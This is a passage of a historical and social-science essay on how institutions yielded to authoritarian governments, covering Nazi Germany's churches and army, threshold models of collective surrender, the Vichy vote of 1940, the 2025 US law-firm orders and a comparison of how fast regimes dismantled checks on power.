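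Rossol and Ziemann argue that self-coordination, emergency law and violence together made the Nazi takeover possible. They locate self-coordination mainly in the Protestant middle classes and argue that without it the one-party state would not have come about as quickly or smoothly. For the universities, they adopt a distinction by the historian Dieter Langewiesche. Some professors, mainly in the humanities and social sciences, conformed because they misjudged what the Nazis wanted. Others, mainly natural scientists, identified with the regime and offered it programmes such as "racial hygiene". A smaller group tried to protect the university by keeping its distance from politics.

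The objection to the term "self-coordination" is that it can make a surrender under threat look voluntary. Watermann raised this about the white-collar union GDA, whose board resigned in front of armed men. Celle is an even clearer case. The lawyers' old board there refused to resign, and the vote that replaced it took place in front of the SA, but anyone who read only the new board's resolutions would conclude that the lawyers had chosen their Nazi leaders.

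The word also implies that an association has a single will. When a Nazi minority takes over a club from inside with help from the police or the ministry, some members are coordinating the others. Even where nobody had threatened an association, its board had seen what was happening to the unions and the left and could guess the consequences of refusing.

Such fear was too widespread to explain why organisations behaved differently. The football clubs went further than anyone had asked, and the engineers used their early conversion to defeat a rival Nazi. The women's federation, under the same general threat, preferred to dissolve. "Self-coordination" describes the footballers and engineers well but is misleading for Celle. The DAV falls in between, because its delegates voted for the merger themselves, but only after an ultimatum and seven weeks after their board had refused.

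## The limits of control over the churches and the army

By the end of 1933 the government had taken over or dissolved most of the institutions that could have restrained it, but the churches and the army kept more of their independence. The Nazis failed to put all Protestants under one bishop, the Catholic bishops still answered to Rome, and the generals largely ran the army themselves until 1938.

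### The attempt at a single Protestant church

About 40 million Germans were Protestants and 20 million were Catholics. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The German Churches and the Nazi State*, most Protestants belonged to the German Evangelical Church, a group of 28 regional churches with a long tradition of loyalty to the state. A movement inside it, the German Christians, accepted much of Nazi racial ideology and wanted a single "Reich Church". Their candidate for Reich bishop was Ludwig Müller, a former naval chaplain and a confidant of Hitler.

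The government called church elections for 23 July 1933. Time reported that opponents of the German Christians could not speak on the radio. Hitler endorsed the movement on air the night before the vote, and the party helped with its organisation and propaganda (German History in Documents and Images' *Election Propaganda on the Church Steps*). The German Christians won about two thirds of the vote and a majority in seven of the main Prussian church's eight provincial synods (church parliaments). *The 1933 German Protestant Church Elections* (1980) explains that Westphalia was the exception mainly because its deliberately undemocratic system filtered out Nazi sympathisers before they reached the higher synods. On 27 September a national synod elected Müller unanimously, while uniformed supporters surrounded the delegates.

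Earlier that month the Prussian church had adopted an "Aryan paragraph", modelled on the civil service law, which excluded pastors of Jewish descent. Martin Niemöller, a pastor in the Berlin suburb of Dahlem, wrote to colleagues proposing a Pastors' Emergency League to oppose it. About 7,000 pastors, more than a third of the total, had joined by January 1934. The German Christians damaged themselves in November, when one of their speakers told a Berlin rally that the church should give up the Old Testament. Hitler then publicly distanced himself from the movement but ordered Müller to stay in office, according to APuZ (1956), a journal of Germany's federal agency for civic education.

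From 29 to 31 May 1934, 139 delegates from Lutheran, Reformed and United churches met in Barmen, part of Wuppertal. They adopted, without amendment, a declaration written mostly by the theologian Karl Barth (EKD's *The Barmen Declaration*). It became the founding document of the Confessing Church, which opposed the German Christians from within the Evangelical Church. The fourth thesis, as translated in the United Church of Christ's *Barmen Declaration*, rejects giving the church "special leaders [Führer] vested with ruling authority". The fifth denies that the state can be "the sole and total order of human life", but it also expresses gratitude to God for the state and accepts its use of force. The declaration named the German Christians and the church administration as its opponents, and it did not mention Jews.

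### The two bishops

Müller and his legal administrator, August Jäger, spent 1934 forcing the regional churches into the Reich Church. By October, Time magazine counted only two holdouts, Württemberg under Bishop Theophil Wurm and Bavaria under Bishop Hans Meiser. Müller put Wurm on compulsory leave in mid-September. Wurm told his parishes not to pay church funds to Müller's commissioner, and most of his pastors read out a declaration of loyalty to him, although he had warned them of serious consequences (Waikato Times' *Church in Germany* (1934)). In a vote, 95 per cent of Württemberg's clergy backed him. In early October the authorities confined him to his house.

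On 11 October Jäger announced that he was splitting the Bavarian church into two dioceses and retiring Meiser. Meiser told a congregation of 5,000 that he would resist, and several people were hurt when police broke up the cheering crowd outside (Evening Post's *The Nazi Wedge* (1934)). Meiser too was soon under house arrest. Farmers from Franconia, the Protestant part of Bavaria, sent a delegation to the authorities in Munich. On 20 October a Confessing synod at Dahlem told parishes to take no instructions from Müller's church government, and two days later 850 clergy met in Nuremberg to demand the withdrawal of the state's commissioners.

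Jäger resigned on 26 October, writing that he had fulfilled his task. The authorities released the bishops, and Hitler received them a few days later. On 4 November tens of thousands of Protestants welcomed Meiser in Nuremberg, although the regional Nazi leader, Julius Streicher, had forbidden it (Taranaki Daily News, *Bishops Released*, 1934). Müller kept his title until 1945 but achieved neither a united church nor complete state control (German History in Documents and Images).

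The government continued to persecute clergy. In March 1935 it briefly detained more than 700 pastors over a protest statement read from Confessing Church pulpits, and Niemöller later spent seven years in concentration camps.

### The treaty with the Vatican

The Catholic Church settled with the government at the outset. Some bishops had forbidden Catholics to join the Nazi Party before 1933, but they dropped the ban after Hitler praised Christianity in his Reichstag speech of 23 March 1933. On 20 July Papen and Cardinal Eugenio Pacelli, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed a treaty, the Reich Concordat. The table is based on the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Reich Concordat between the Holy See and the German Reich*.

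| Subject | What the Church kept | What it conceded or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | Its own rules, free contact with Rome and the right to publish pastoral letters | Self-government applied only "within the limits of the law that applies to all" |
| Bishops | Its existing rights of appointment | The government could raise political objections within 20 days, and new bishops swore loyalty to the Reich |
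| Schools | Catholic schools and religious lessons | Lessons had to stress patriotic duty |
| Associations | Protection for purely religious, cultural and charitable bodies | The two sides would agree later which associations qualified |
| Politics | Freedom to preach Catholic doctrine and morals | Priests had to leave party politics |

Two of these concessions were more serious than they looked. The cabinet could now make law by itself, so it could change "the limits of the law" whenever it liked. Without the list of associations, Catholic youth groups and workers' societies had no secure protection. A secret annex dealt with priests' military service if Germany introduced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles still forbade.

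At a cabinet meeting on 14 July, the day the government banned all other parties, Hitler explained what he had gained from the concordat. *Excerpt from the Minutes of a Conference of Reich Ministers* (German History in Documents and Images) lists the Vatican's willingness to negotiate at all, the bishops' commitment to the state, and the Church's withdrawal from parties and Christian trade unions. Hitler refused to discuss the details and said that any shortcomings could be "rectified later when the foreign policy situation was better", so he evidently did not regard the terms as permanent.

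The Church got some immediate relief. Time reported that Hitler freed priests held on political charges and let dissolved Catholic organisations re-form. Over the next few years, however, the government closed Catholic schools and broke up the youth groups. When priests read out a papal letter of protest in 1937, the Gestapo seized copies from diocesan offices. The Church still kept its bishops, parishes and pulpits.

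### The army's bargain

On 3 February 1933, four days after taking office, Hitler spoke to senior commanders over dinner at the home of General Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord, the head of the army command. According to notes taken by General Liebmann, one of the guests, and published in German History in Documents and Images as *Hitler’s Comments at a Dinner with the Chiefs of the Army*, Hitler promised to restore conscription and build up the armed forces. He said the army would stay out of politics and leave the domestic struggle to the Nazi organisations, and that he did not intend to merge it with the SA. He also spoke of removing "the cancer of Democracy" and perhaps conquering land in the east.

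The commanders had little reason to object, since most of them also opposed democracy and wanted a bigger army. Keeping out of politics, though it sounded neutral, meant that the army would not protect anyone from the SA. Five weeks later, Held's government in Bavaria asked the army for help and got none. Hammerstein, a firm opponent of the Nazis, resigned at the end of the year. Hitler wanted Walther von Reichenau, a general close to the party, to succeed him, but Hindenburg insisted on Werner von Fritsch.

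Blomberg, the defence minister, tried to prove that Hitler could rely on the army and did not need the SA. In February 1934 he put the Nazi eagle and swastika on uniforms and applied the civil service law's "Aryan" rule to soldiers, under which about 70 men lost their careers. At the end of that month Hitler told Röhm and Blomberg that the army alone would defend the country. On 30 June the army gave the SS weapons and transport for the killings that ended the conservatives' hopes of restraining Hitler.

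The killings removed the SA as a rival to the army but strengthened a new one, the SS. In July Hitler made the SS independent of the SA, and he soon let it form armed units.

On 2 August, the day Hindenburg died, soldiers swore "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name. Blomberg and Reichenau had prepared the oath, and the law requiring it followed on 20 August. Historians usually explain that the two men hoped to bind Hitler to the army and keep the party at a distance. But the oath bound only the soldiers, and many officers later gave it as their reason for not joining plots against him.

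By 1938 Hitler had enlarged the army. At a meeting in November 1937, Blomberg and Fritsch had objected to his plans for war against Austria and Czechoslovakia. In January 1938 Blomberg married a woman with a police record for posing for pornographic photographs, and Göring took the file to Hitler. Fritsch faced a charge of homosexuality that rested on a blackmailer's false evidence. Both men were out of office by 4 February. A military court cleared Fritsch in March, but he did not get his command back.

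Hitler abolished Blomberg's ministry and took over its powers. *Herr Hitler And The Army*, a newspaper comment from January 1939, quotes him saying he would exercise supreme command "directly and personally", although it wrongly dates this to May. No general resigned in protest on Fritsch's behalf. The army remained the only institution able to remove Hitler by force, and some of its officers tried to do so in July 1944.

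### Four explanations for partial survival

A separate chain of command best explains why the Nazis did not take over the Catholic Church. The pope chose or confirmed the bishops, so the Nazis had no church election to win. Protestants elected their parish councils, which gave the German Christians a way in. The Protestant church in Westphalia escaped a German Christian takeover partly because its rules were less democratic.

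In May 1933 the Bavarian synod gave Meiser sweeping powers under a church enabling act, parts of which copied Hitler's Enabling Act word for word. *Die Landeskirche in Bayern*, a study of the Bavarian church, says that this helped to preserve the church because Meiser was a committed Lutheran, whereas similar acts had disastrous results elsewhere.

The same weakness ruined the army's position. The president was its commander-in-chief until August 1934, and this could matter, as Hindenburg's choice of Fritsch shows. But Vogelsang (1954), who edited Liebmann's notes, writes that the main influence over military policy had already shifted from the army command to the ministry by the time Wilhelm Groener became minister in 1928. Hitler could therefore get most of what he wanted through Blomberg. The state governments and unions also had their own leaders, but the police arrested or displaced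 them.

When the authorities detained the two bishops, church members protested in large numbers, which nobody had done for the union leaders. Churchgoers already met every Sunday, so nobody had to call a meeting. The government also could not easily dismiss them as Marxists. In some small Protestant villages in Bavaria the Nazis had won more than 90 per cent of the vote in 1932, so many of the protesters had probably voted for them.

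It is hard to say how much the crowds achieved alone, because foreign opinion also put pressure on Hitler's government. Helmreich (1969), in *The Arrest and Freeing of the Protestant Bishops of Württemberg and Bavaria*, cites a report of 22 September from the London embassy that warned of catastrophic effects. The passage is heavily underlined, and a marginal note records that Hitler knew of it. George Bell, the bishop of Chichester, and the archbishop of Canterbury also complained to German diplomats. The Saar, a region under League of Nations rule, was due to vote in January 1935 on rejoining Germany, and a Protestant leader there warned Hitler that the conflict was endangering the result. Wurm later thanked the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, for his part in the outcome. The protests added to the foreign pressure, since foreign newspapers would have had less to report if the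 parishes had accepted Jäger's commissioners.

The army kept its protection mainly because the government needed it. Nobody else could train a mass army, and Röhm's SA would have frightened Germany's neighbours before it was ready to fight. This protection lasted as long as the generals were hard to replace, and by 1938 Hitler could find others willing to serve. He needed the churches much less, mainly to keep quiet while Germany was weak abroad, as his remark about rectifying the Concordat implies.

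Early bargains are the weakest of the four explanations. The ADGB, the main union federation, offered Hitler its cooperation in April 1933, and he destroyed it within weeks. The Protestant bishops had no treaty like the Concordat, yet they kept about as much independence as the Catholics. Hitler kept his promises to the army for five years because rearmament served his aims. The bargains probably did more to determine what the bishops and generals kept silent about than to protect their independence.

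### Whose rights they defended

The Emergency League's protest against the "Aryan paragraph" is the clearest example of clergy defending people whom the Nazis classed as Jews. The protest concerned only a few dozen pastors. The League objected to the rule as interference in the church's choice of ministers, and its members did not fight the same rule in the civil service. In April 1933 the Bavarian church had promised the new state its "joyful and active" cooperation. Meiser had written in 1926 that Jews corrupted the nation, so his resistance in 1934 was not a defence of everyone's rights. Wilhelm von Pechmann, a former president of the Bavarian synod, protested against the church's silence about the Jews and left the church in 1934.

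The officers behaved much the same way. Erich von Manstein, then a colonel, objected in writing to the dismissal of Jewish soldiers, but on the grounds of the army's honour and its duty to comrades. The generals accepted Schleicher's murder and did not defend the unions, the states or the courts.

The churches sometimes used the independence they had kept to defend others. In July 1940 Wurm wrote to Frick to protest against the secret killing of disabled patients, many of whom came from church-run homes. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings from the pulpit. Hitler stopped the central gassing programme three weeks later, though historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed to this, and doctors went on killing patients by other means. Large-scale deportation of Jews from Germany began that October, and no bishop of either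 church preached a comparable sermon against it.

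## Models of how groups surrender together

Bishops Wurm and Meiser held out in 1934 partly because most of their clergy held out with them. The authorities could easily punish one disobedient pastor but not several hundred. Refusing becomes more dangerous when most people are giving in. Social scientists have built models of how each person's choice depends on what others do, and these models help to separate the two explanations for a rapid collapse, cascade and common cause.

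### Granovetter's threshold model

The best-known model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes people who each choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out, when the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the share of the group he must see join before he joins. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will act alone. The threshold combines everything that affects the decision, so an ambitious sympathiser and a frightened opponent can have the same one.

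Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is at most x. If a share x has joined so far, everyone with a threshold of x or less joins next, and the new share is F(x). This repeats until nobody else joins, which happens when x = F(x), a point called an equilibrium. In the simple version of the model, nobody who has joined leaves.

Suppose ten associations are deciding whether to accept Nazi leaders, and each can see what the others have done. Each has a threshold, the number of others that must accept before it will, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9.

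| Case | Thresholds | Total conforming after each round | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| A decree then lowers every threshold by one | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 10 |

In the original group, the association with threshold 0 conforms whatever the others do. Its example is enough for the association with threshold 1, those two are enough for the next, and eventually all ten conform. In the second case, one association is slightly more cautious. The first association still conforms, but no other follows.

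The decree in the third case makes refusal riskier for everyone, which lowers every threshold except the one already at 0. Two associations now need only one predecessor, and all ten conform in six rounds instead of ten. The decree also makes the cascade harder to stop. In the original group, if any association except the last refused unconditionally, everyone with a higher threshold would hold out too. After the decree, a single refusal stops nobody else unless it comes from the association that would have gone first.

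So common cause and cascade can be parts of one process. The decree is a common cause because it changes every association's threshold, but nine of the ten still wait for another to conform first. If the decree were harsh enough to reduce every threshold to zero, all ten would conform at once, regardless of what the others did. To tell these cases apart, a historian has to ask whether the others would still have conformed if an early conformer had refused.

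The first two groups are almost identical, yet an observer would probably call one eager and the other principled. Granovetter warns against inferring what people wanted from what the group did. Nearly all the German associations of 1933 conformed, but that does not show that nearly all their members wanted to.

### Small differences, friends and hidden opinions

Larger groups can be just as sensitive to small changes. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds varied. As it increased towards about 12.2, the number who joined rose gradually to six. Just past that point the number jumped to nearly 100, because enough people now had low thresholds to draw in the majority, whose thresholds were near the average.

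Chance also matters. Granovetter imagined a city where people's thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and where crowds of 100 formed at random. Each crowd has a 37 per cent chance of containing no instigator, and a 14 per cent chance of containing one instigator but nobody ready to follow him. About half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, although they all came from the same city. By the same logic, two German towns with similar people could have conformed at different speeds partly by luck.

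People also give some examples more weight than others. In Granovetter's illustration, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and a man with a threshold of 50 per cent is watching. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. With that weighting, 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins too. Granovetter mentions the spread of Nazi Party membership as a possible application of his model. The weighting of friends would fit the finding that membership jumped most in 1933 in places where teachers and doctors already belonged.

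The economist Timur Kuran added, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and still collapse after a small, almost accidental rise in visible opposition. Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise everyone, but his reasoning also applies to takeovers. A club member who disliked the Nazis but voted for the new chairman looked like a supporter to everybody else in the room, which gave them one more reason to vote the same way.

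If Kuran is right, much of the conformity of 1933 was fragile, and people might have reversed it if they had learned how many others were pretending. The closure of newspapers and the takeover of clubs made that hard to learn. The Protestant crowds of 1934 are one of the few cases in which people saw how many others agreed with them, and Hitler's government gave way on the bishops.

The weakness of all these models is that nobody can observe a threshold directly, so one can invent a set of thresholds to fit any outcome. Testing the models therefore requires cases with independent evidence about who was watching whom.

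### Ermakoff's two routes

Ivan Ermakoff's study of the Enabling Act vote found that most Centre Party deputies were undecided and looking to one another. He distinguishes two ways such a group can end up acting together. The first, which he calls sequential alignment in his Politika article, is the process Granovetter described, in which some members commit themselves in public, their example tips others, and so on.

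His example is the night of 4 August 1789, when the French National Assembly abolished feudal privileges. The session began at 8 p.m. with a decree to restore order in several provinces, where peasants in revolt were destroying castles. Two noblemen proposed ending feudal rights instead, and when commoners attacked feudal abuses, some nobles reacted angrily. Then the duc de Châtelet announced that he was giving up all the feudal rights over his own lands. Other nobles followed at once, then members of the clergy and representatives of the towns and provinces, and by 2.30 a.m. the old legal order was gone.

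Many writers have explained that night as a contagion of enthusiasm. Ermakoff points out that the nobles were hesitating just before Châtelet's statement and that the joy came after it. He argues that a public commitment, made while the group was uncertain, was decisive. An equally public refusal at that moment might have led to the opposite outcome.

The second route is alignment by anticipation. When nobody moves first, each member tries to guess what the group will do and then does the same. Members can guess by sounding one another out informally, or by working out how an event that everyone knows about will affect the others.

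In the second case, only one of the ten associations conforms, but all ten conforming is also an equilibrium. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Granovetter's process stops at the lowest equilibrium because it starts with no one conforming. Anticipation can take the group straight to the highest. If each association expects the other nine to conform, even the most reluctant one, with a threshold of 9, will conform, and the expectations turn out to be correct. A rumour, or a meeting like the Centre's, where Kaas argued for a uniform vote, could therefore produce a surrender that no visible chain of examples would have produced.

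### The French vote of 10 July 1940

Ermakoff's other main case is the French parliament's vote to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and defeated France in six weeks. Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, became head of the government, which signed an armistice on 22 June. His deputy, Pierre Laval, saw the defeat as a chance to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime. Laval put a bill to parliament that would let Pétain's government write a new constitution.

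The armistice did not require any of this, and Belgium and the Netherlands kept their institutions under occupation. The lower house had been left-wing since the 1936 election, and most members did not favour an authoritarian regime. They also knew what the bill meant, because Laval had told them at several meetings and the newspapers were describing a new order. Some who voted for it left the chamber in tears.

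*A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2019), an economic study of who voted no, gives the fullest account of the circumstances. The government had retreated to the spa town of Vichy. Many members of parliament were refugees, soldiers or prisoners of war, and two days before the vote fewer than 300 had arrived. The party organisations had collapsed, and members saw the text only on 9 July. There were rumours of a military coup. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where parliament met, officially to protect it.

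Members voted simultaneously, and the official journal then published each man's vote:

| Vote | Members | Share of those taking part |
|---|---|---|
| For | 569 | 85% |
| Against | 80 | 12% |
| Abstained | 20 | 3% |
| Total | 669 | 100% |

The simultaneous ballot rules out a cascade during the voting, since nobody could wait to see what his colleagues did. Alignment by anticipation fits much better. On 9 July parliament had voted on the principle of revising the constitution, and only three deputies and one senator opposed it. Members could see from this result how small the opposition might be the next day. The result may also have been misleading, because a member could want a new constitution without wanting Pétain to write it. Thirty-eight senators, all war veterans, had proposed that parliament's committees should supervise the drafting. Another 27 members signed a declaration against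 dismantling the republic. Eighty members voted no, so at least 53 of them had not signed that declaration.

Lacroix and his colleagues matched each vote with the member's official biography to test whether politicians from a "democratic dynasty" voted differently. A member belonged to one if a relative had held political office before him and the founder of the political family had opposed one of France's autocratic regimes or supported a republic. In the working paper, 66 of the 847 members of parliament met this definition. The comparison controlled for age, education, profession and political orientation, for whether a member was Jewish, a Freemason or a war veteran, and for whether the Germans occupied his district.

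The published version, *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2023), estimates that members of these families were between 9.6 and 15.1 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to vote no. That is a large difference, since only 12 per cent of all voters did so. Their VoxEU summary (2020) reports that members of these families with less experience in parliament and more in local politics were more likely to vote no.

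The second result is more useful for threshold models. A member who had spent years in parliament had many friends there, and in Granovetter's terms their votes counted double with him. A newer member from a republican family, with his ties back home, was probably thinking of his father or his town council instead. A person can resist a group more easily if the people whose opinion he values are outside it. This matches the German churches, where a bishop could look to his parishes or to Rome.

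The study still explains only a small part of the vote. Even if all 66 members of these families had attended, an effect of 15 percentage points would account for about ten of the 80 no votes. The study is also observational, and republican ancestry is correlated with things that biographies do not record, such as courage or private wealth. It helps explain why some people refused more than why 569 did not.

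### The critics and the common-cause reading

In 2010, the journal Social Science History published a set of generally favorable articles on Ermakoff's book. *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010) calls the book an extremely impressive achievement. But Ermakoff's reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), shows what the critics challenged.

Ari Adut drew attention to coercion and the widespread fear of retaliation in July 1940. He also thought opportunism deserved more weight, since some members may have voted yes because they expected to do well under Pétain. Fear and opportunism can each produce a common vote without alignment. If 500 members each feared arrest, or each wanted a post, they would vote the same way even if none of them knew what the others were thinking.

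Common causes are a serious rival explanation for why members voted alike. The military defeat hit every member at once and discredited the republic in the eyes of many, and Pétain's prestige also affected everyone. The voting records cannot easily separate these shared causes from members' influence on one another. Lacroix and his colleagues included in their analysis the share of other members from the same district who voted no, but they note that a link between that share and a member's own vote could come from local conditions, conversations between members or peer pressure.

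The best evidence for alignment is that some members cried over their own yes votes. Those who agreed with Laval had no reason to cry, and opportunists had little. Fear could explain the tears, but the 80 who voted no faced the same police outside the building. Fear alone is therefore an incomplete explanation, as Ermakoff argued about the Reichstag, though people differ in how much fear they can bear.

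Another criticism concerns scope. *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010) describes the theory as formal and applicable to any group that faces persecution and must choose between resistance and surrender. The reply also raises the indeterminacy of the processes as an issue, and the title of *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010) points to the same difficulty. Alignment explains why undecided people end up voting together, but does not by itself explain why they all vote yes.

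At Vichy, the common causes probably determined which way members leaned. The government was pushing Laval's bill, and the defeat, Pétain's reputation and the rumours of a coup all gave members reasons to accept it. Alignment then turned that leaning into an 85 per cent majority. Common causes and alignment together also fit the Centre Party better than either does alone. They fit the German states less well, because Held's cabinet in Bavaria refused and Berlin overruled it, so his threshold made no difference. A threshold model applies only where an institution's consent is needed or at least useful.

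### The American law firms of 2025

A recent American case offers a different kind of test, because organisations under similar pressure publicly made opposite choices. The comparison is only about how organisations respond to pressure and to one another, and does not imply that the governments are alike.

In March and April 2025 President Donald Trump signed executive orders that threatened several large law firms' security clearances, their access to federal buildings and officials, and their clients' business with the government. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* explains why he singled out each firm. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton in the 2016 campaign. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers from the investigation into Russian interference in that election, and Paul Weiss had employed a lawyer who later investigated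 Trump's finances. Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company in its lawsuit against Fox News.

| Date | Orders and court decisions | What the firms did |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 March 2025 | Trump signed the order against Perkins Coie; a judge temporarily blocked much of it on 12 March | Perkins Coie sued |
| 14–20 March | Trump signed the order against Paul Weiss, then agreed to withdraw it | Paul Weiss settled |
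| 25–28 March | Trump signed orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale; judges temporarily blocked much of both | Both firms sued on 28 March; Skadden settled the same day |
| 1–2 April | None | Willkie Farr and Milbank settled |
| 9–15 April | Trump signed the order against Susman Godfrey; a judge temporarily blocked much of it | Susman Godfrey sued and five other firms settled, all on 11 April |
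| 2 May – 27 June | Four district judges, in separate cases, ruled for the firms that had sued | None |
| 2–3 March 2026 | The Justice Department dropped its appeals, then revived them within a day | None |
| 14 May 2026 | A three-judge appeals panel heard the four cases | None |

The settling firms promised free legal work for causes the White House supported, worth nearly $1 billion in total by the White House's count. According to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*, several prominent lawyers then left some of these firms, calling the agreements a capitulation.

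All four district judges found the orders unconstitutional, and some compared them to the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era. The administration argues that the judges are intruding on the president's powers. In a court filing in March 2026, it said the president was entitled to address "invidious racial discrimination, national security risks, and other problems" at certain firms. *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a government lawyer said at the May hearing that decisions about security clearances belonged to the president and that the judges had acted because they disliked the orders. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that lawyers could not represent their clients properly if they feared reprisals. The panel did not say when it would rule.

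The settlements look at first like Granovetter's cascade. One firm had settled by 20 March, two by 28 March, four by 2 April and nine by 11 April. Each settlement made it less embarrassing for the next firm to settle, and perhaps more dangerous to be among the few holdouts. The variation among the firms also fits a model in which organisations have different thresholds.

But the firms' positions explain much of the pattern, even if no firm imitated another. Of the five firms that faced an order, four sued and one settled. Eight more settled before Trump had signed an order against them. A firm under an order had already suffered some of the damage and had something to challenge in court, while a firm without one could still avoid the damage by making a deal. The type of work probably mattered too. Susman Godfrey, which sued, earns its money from litigation, while several of the firms that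 settled earn much of theirs from mergers, which often need the government's approval.

The five settlements on 11 April are also poor evidence that firms followed one another's example. Firms that announce deals on the same day have probably been negotiating at the same time, and may have been talking to one another. If they were talking, the settlements were closer to Ermakoff's second route, in which members of a group sound one another out and form a shared expectation.

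The early court decisions are the hardest fact for a simple threshold model to explain. Perkins Coie had won temporary protection before any firm settled, which should have made refusal look safer, but nine firms settled anyway. Part of the reason may be that a judge who blocks an order cannot make clients stay. Polantz (2026), in *Trump administration drops suits against law firms with ties to Democrats*, reports that firms including Perkins Coie saw the president's opposition as a threat to their client base that could also drive out the partners who brought in business. Other firms would have seen that Perkins Coie was still in commercial danger despite its legal victory.

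The model should also account for how refusals spread. Granovetter's simple version counts only the people who have joined, so it treats a firm that sues the same as one that has not yet decided. But Jenner & Block and WilmerHale could see that Perkins Coie had sued and won a first ruling, and they sued within three days of the orders against them. Their example did not prevent the April settlements, but it may help explain why the firms that Trump targeted later than Paul Weiss all refused to settle.

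The settlements seem to have stopped in April 2025, before the first final ruling. The remaining firms may have had higher thresholds, or the White House may have stopped pressing them. One would need to know what the partners of Skadden or Milbank said to each other in late March to tell which explanation is right, and whether the Paul Weiss deal led the others to settle.

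## Why some seizures of power take months and others take years

Hitler's government disabled the main checks on its power in a little over five months. Mussolini took four years to get as far in Italy. The Communists in Czechoslovakia took about three months, and they controlled the cabinet within five days.

The table starts each case at the first unlawful or emergency step and ends it when neither parliament nor the courts could overrule the government. Hungary's government did not begin with such a step, so its entry starts when Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010. The entry ends in 2018 because *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy from that year. Such a state holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. The report comes from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores how democratic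 countries have been since 1789.

| Country | First step | Main checks gone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 5 April 1992: the president closed Congress | April 1992: he dismissed most of the Supreme Court | Under a month |
| Czechoslovakia | 21 February 1948: the prime minister called for "action committees" | 30 May 1948: an election with a single list | Three months |
| Turkey | 16 July 2016: suspension of 2,745 judges | 12 October 2016: the Constitutional Court declined to review emergency decrees | Three months |
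| El Salvador | 1 May 2021: parliament dismissed the constitutional judges | 3 September 2021: their successors let the president stand again | Four months |
| Germany | 4 February 1933: a decree restricted newspapers and meetings | 14 July 1933: the Nazi Party became the only legal party | Five months |
| Italy | 28 October 1922: the Fascists marched on Rome | November 1926: a ban on opposition parties | Four years |
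| Hungary | May 2010: Orbán took office | 2018, though the opposition could still win an election in 2026 | Eight years |
| South Korea | 3 December 2024: the president declared martial law | Never | Failed within hours |

Some of these dates are debatable. Turkey's could be years earlier, because Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had governed since 2003 and weakened several checks before the 2016 coup attempt.

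### Czechoslovakia, Peru and El Salvador

The Czechoslovak Communists won 38 per cent of the vote in 1946. Their leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister, and they held the interior ministry. In February 1948 non-Communist ministers objected that the ministry was replacing police commanders in Prague with Communists. On 20 February twelve of the 26 ministers resigned, expecting President Edvard Beneš to refuse their resignations or call an election. But the other fourteen stayed, so Gottwald still had a government.

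The next day he called on his supporters to form action committees. These groups of Communists and sympathisers inside ministries, newspapers, universities, factories and sports clubs expelled colleagues and took control of the institutions. An armed workers' militia paraded in Prague, and the army stayed in its barracks. Beneš gave way on 25 February. The committees did much the same work as the Nazi activists in German associations in the spring of 1933, but faster, because the party leadership had called for them everywhere at once.

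In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori had no such organisation, and his party held only about a fifth of the seats in Congress. On the night of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was closing Congress and "reorganising" the courts. Soldiers surrounded both and detained opposition politicians, and the military commanders declared their support. This was a self-coup, in which someone who already holds office lawfully seizes unlawful powers. Polls showed that a large majority approved. Peruvians had lived through inflation of more than 7,000 per cent in 1990 and a war with the Shining Path guerrillas. Most clubs, unions and newspapers continued to operate.

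In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in the legislature in February 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new legislature dismissed the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber and the attorney general, and police escorted the replacements to their offices that night. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade it. Bukele declared a state of emergency only in March 2022, after gangs had killed 87 people in a weekend.

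### Turkey after July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016 a group of Turkish officers tried to overthrow Erdoğan. They bombed parliament and occupied the bridges over the Bosphorus, but the government was back in control within hours. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites official figures of 246 dead and 8,651 soldiers involved, or 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States and once Erdoğan's ally.

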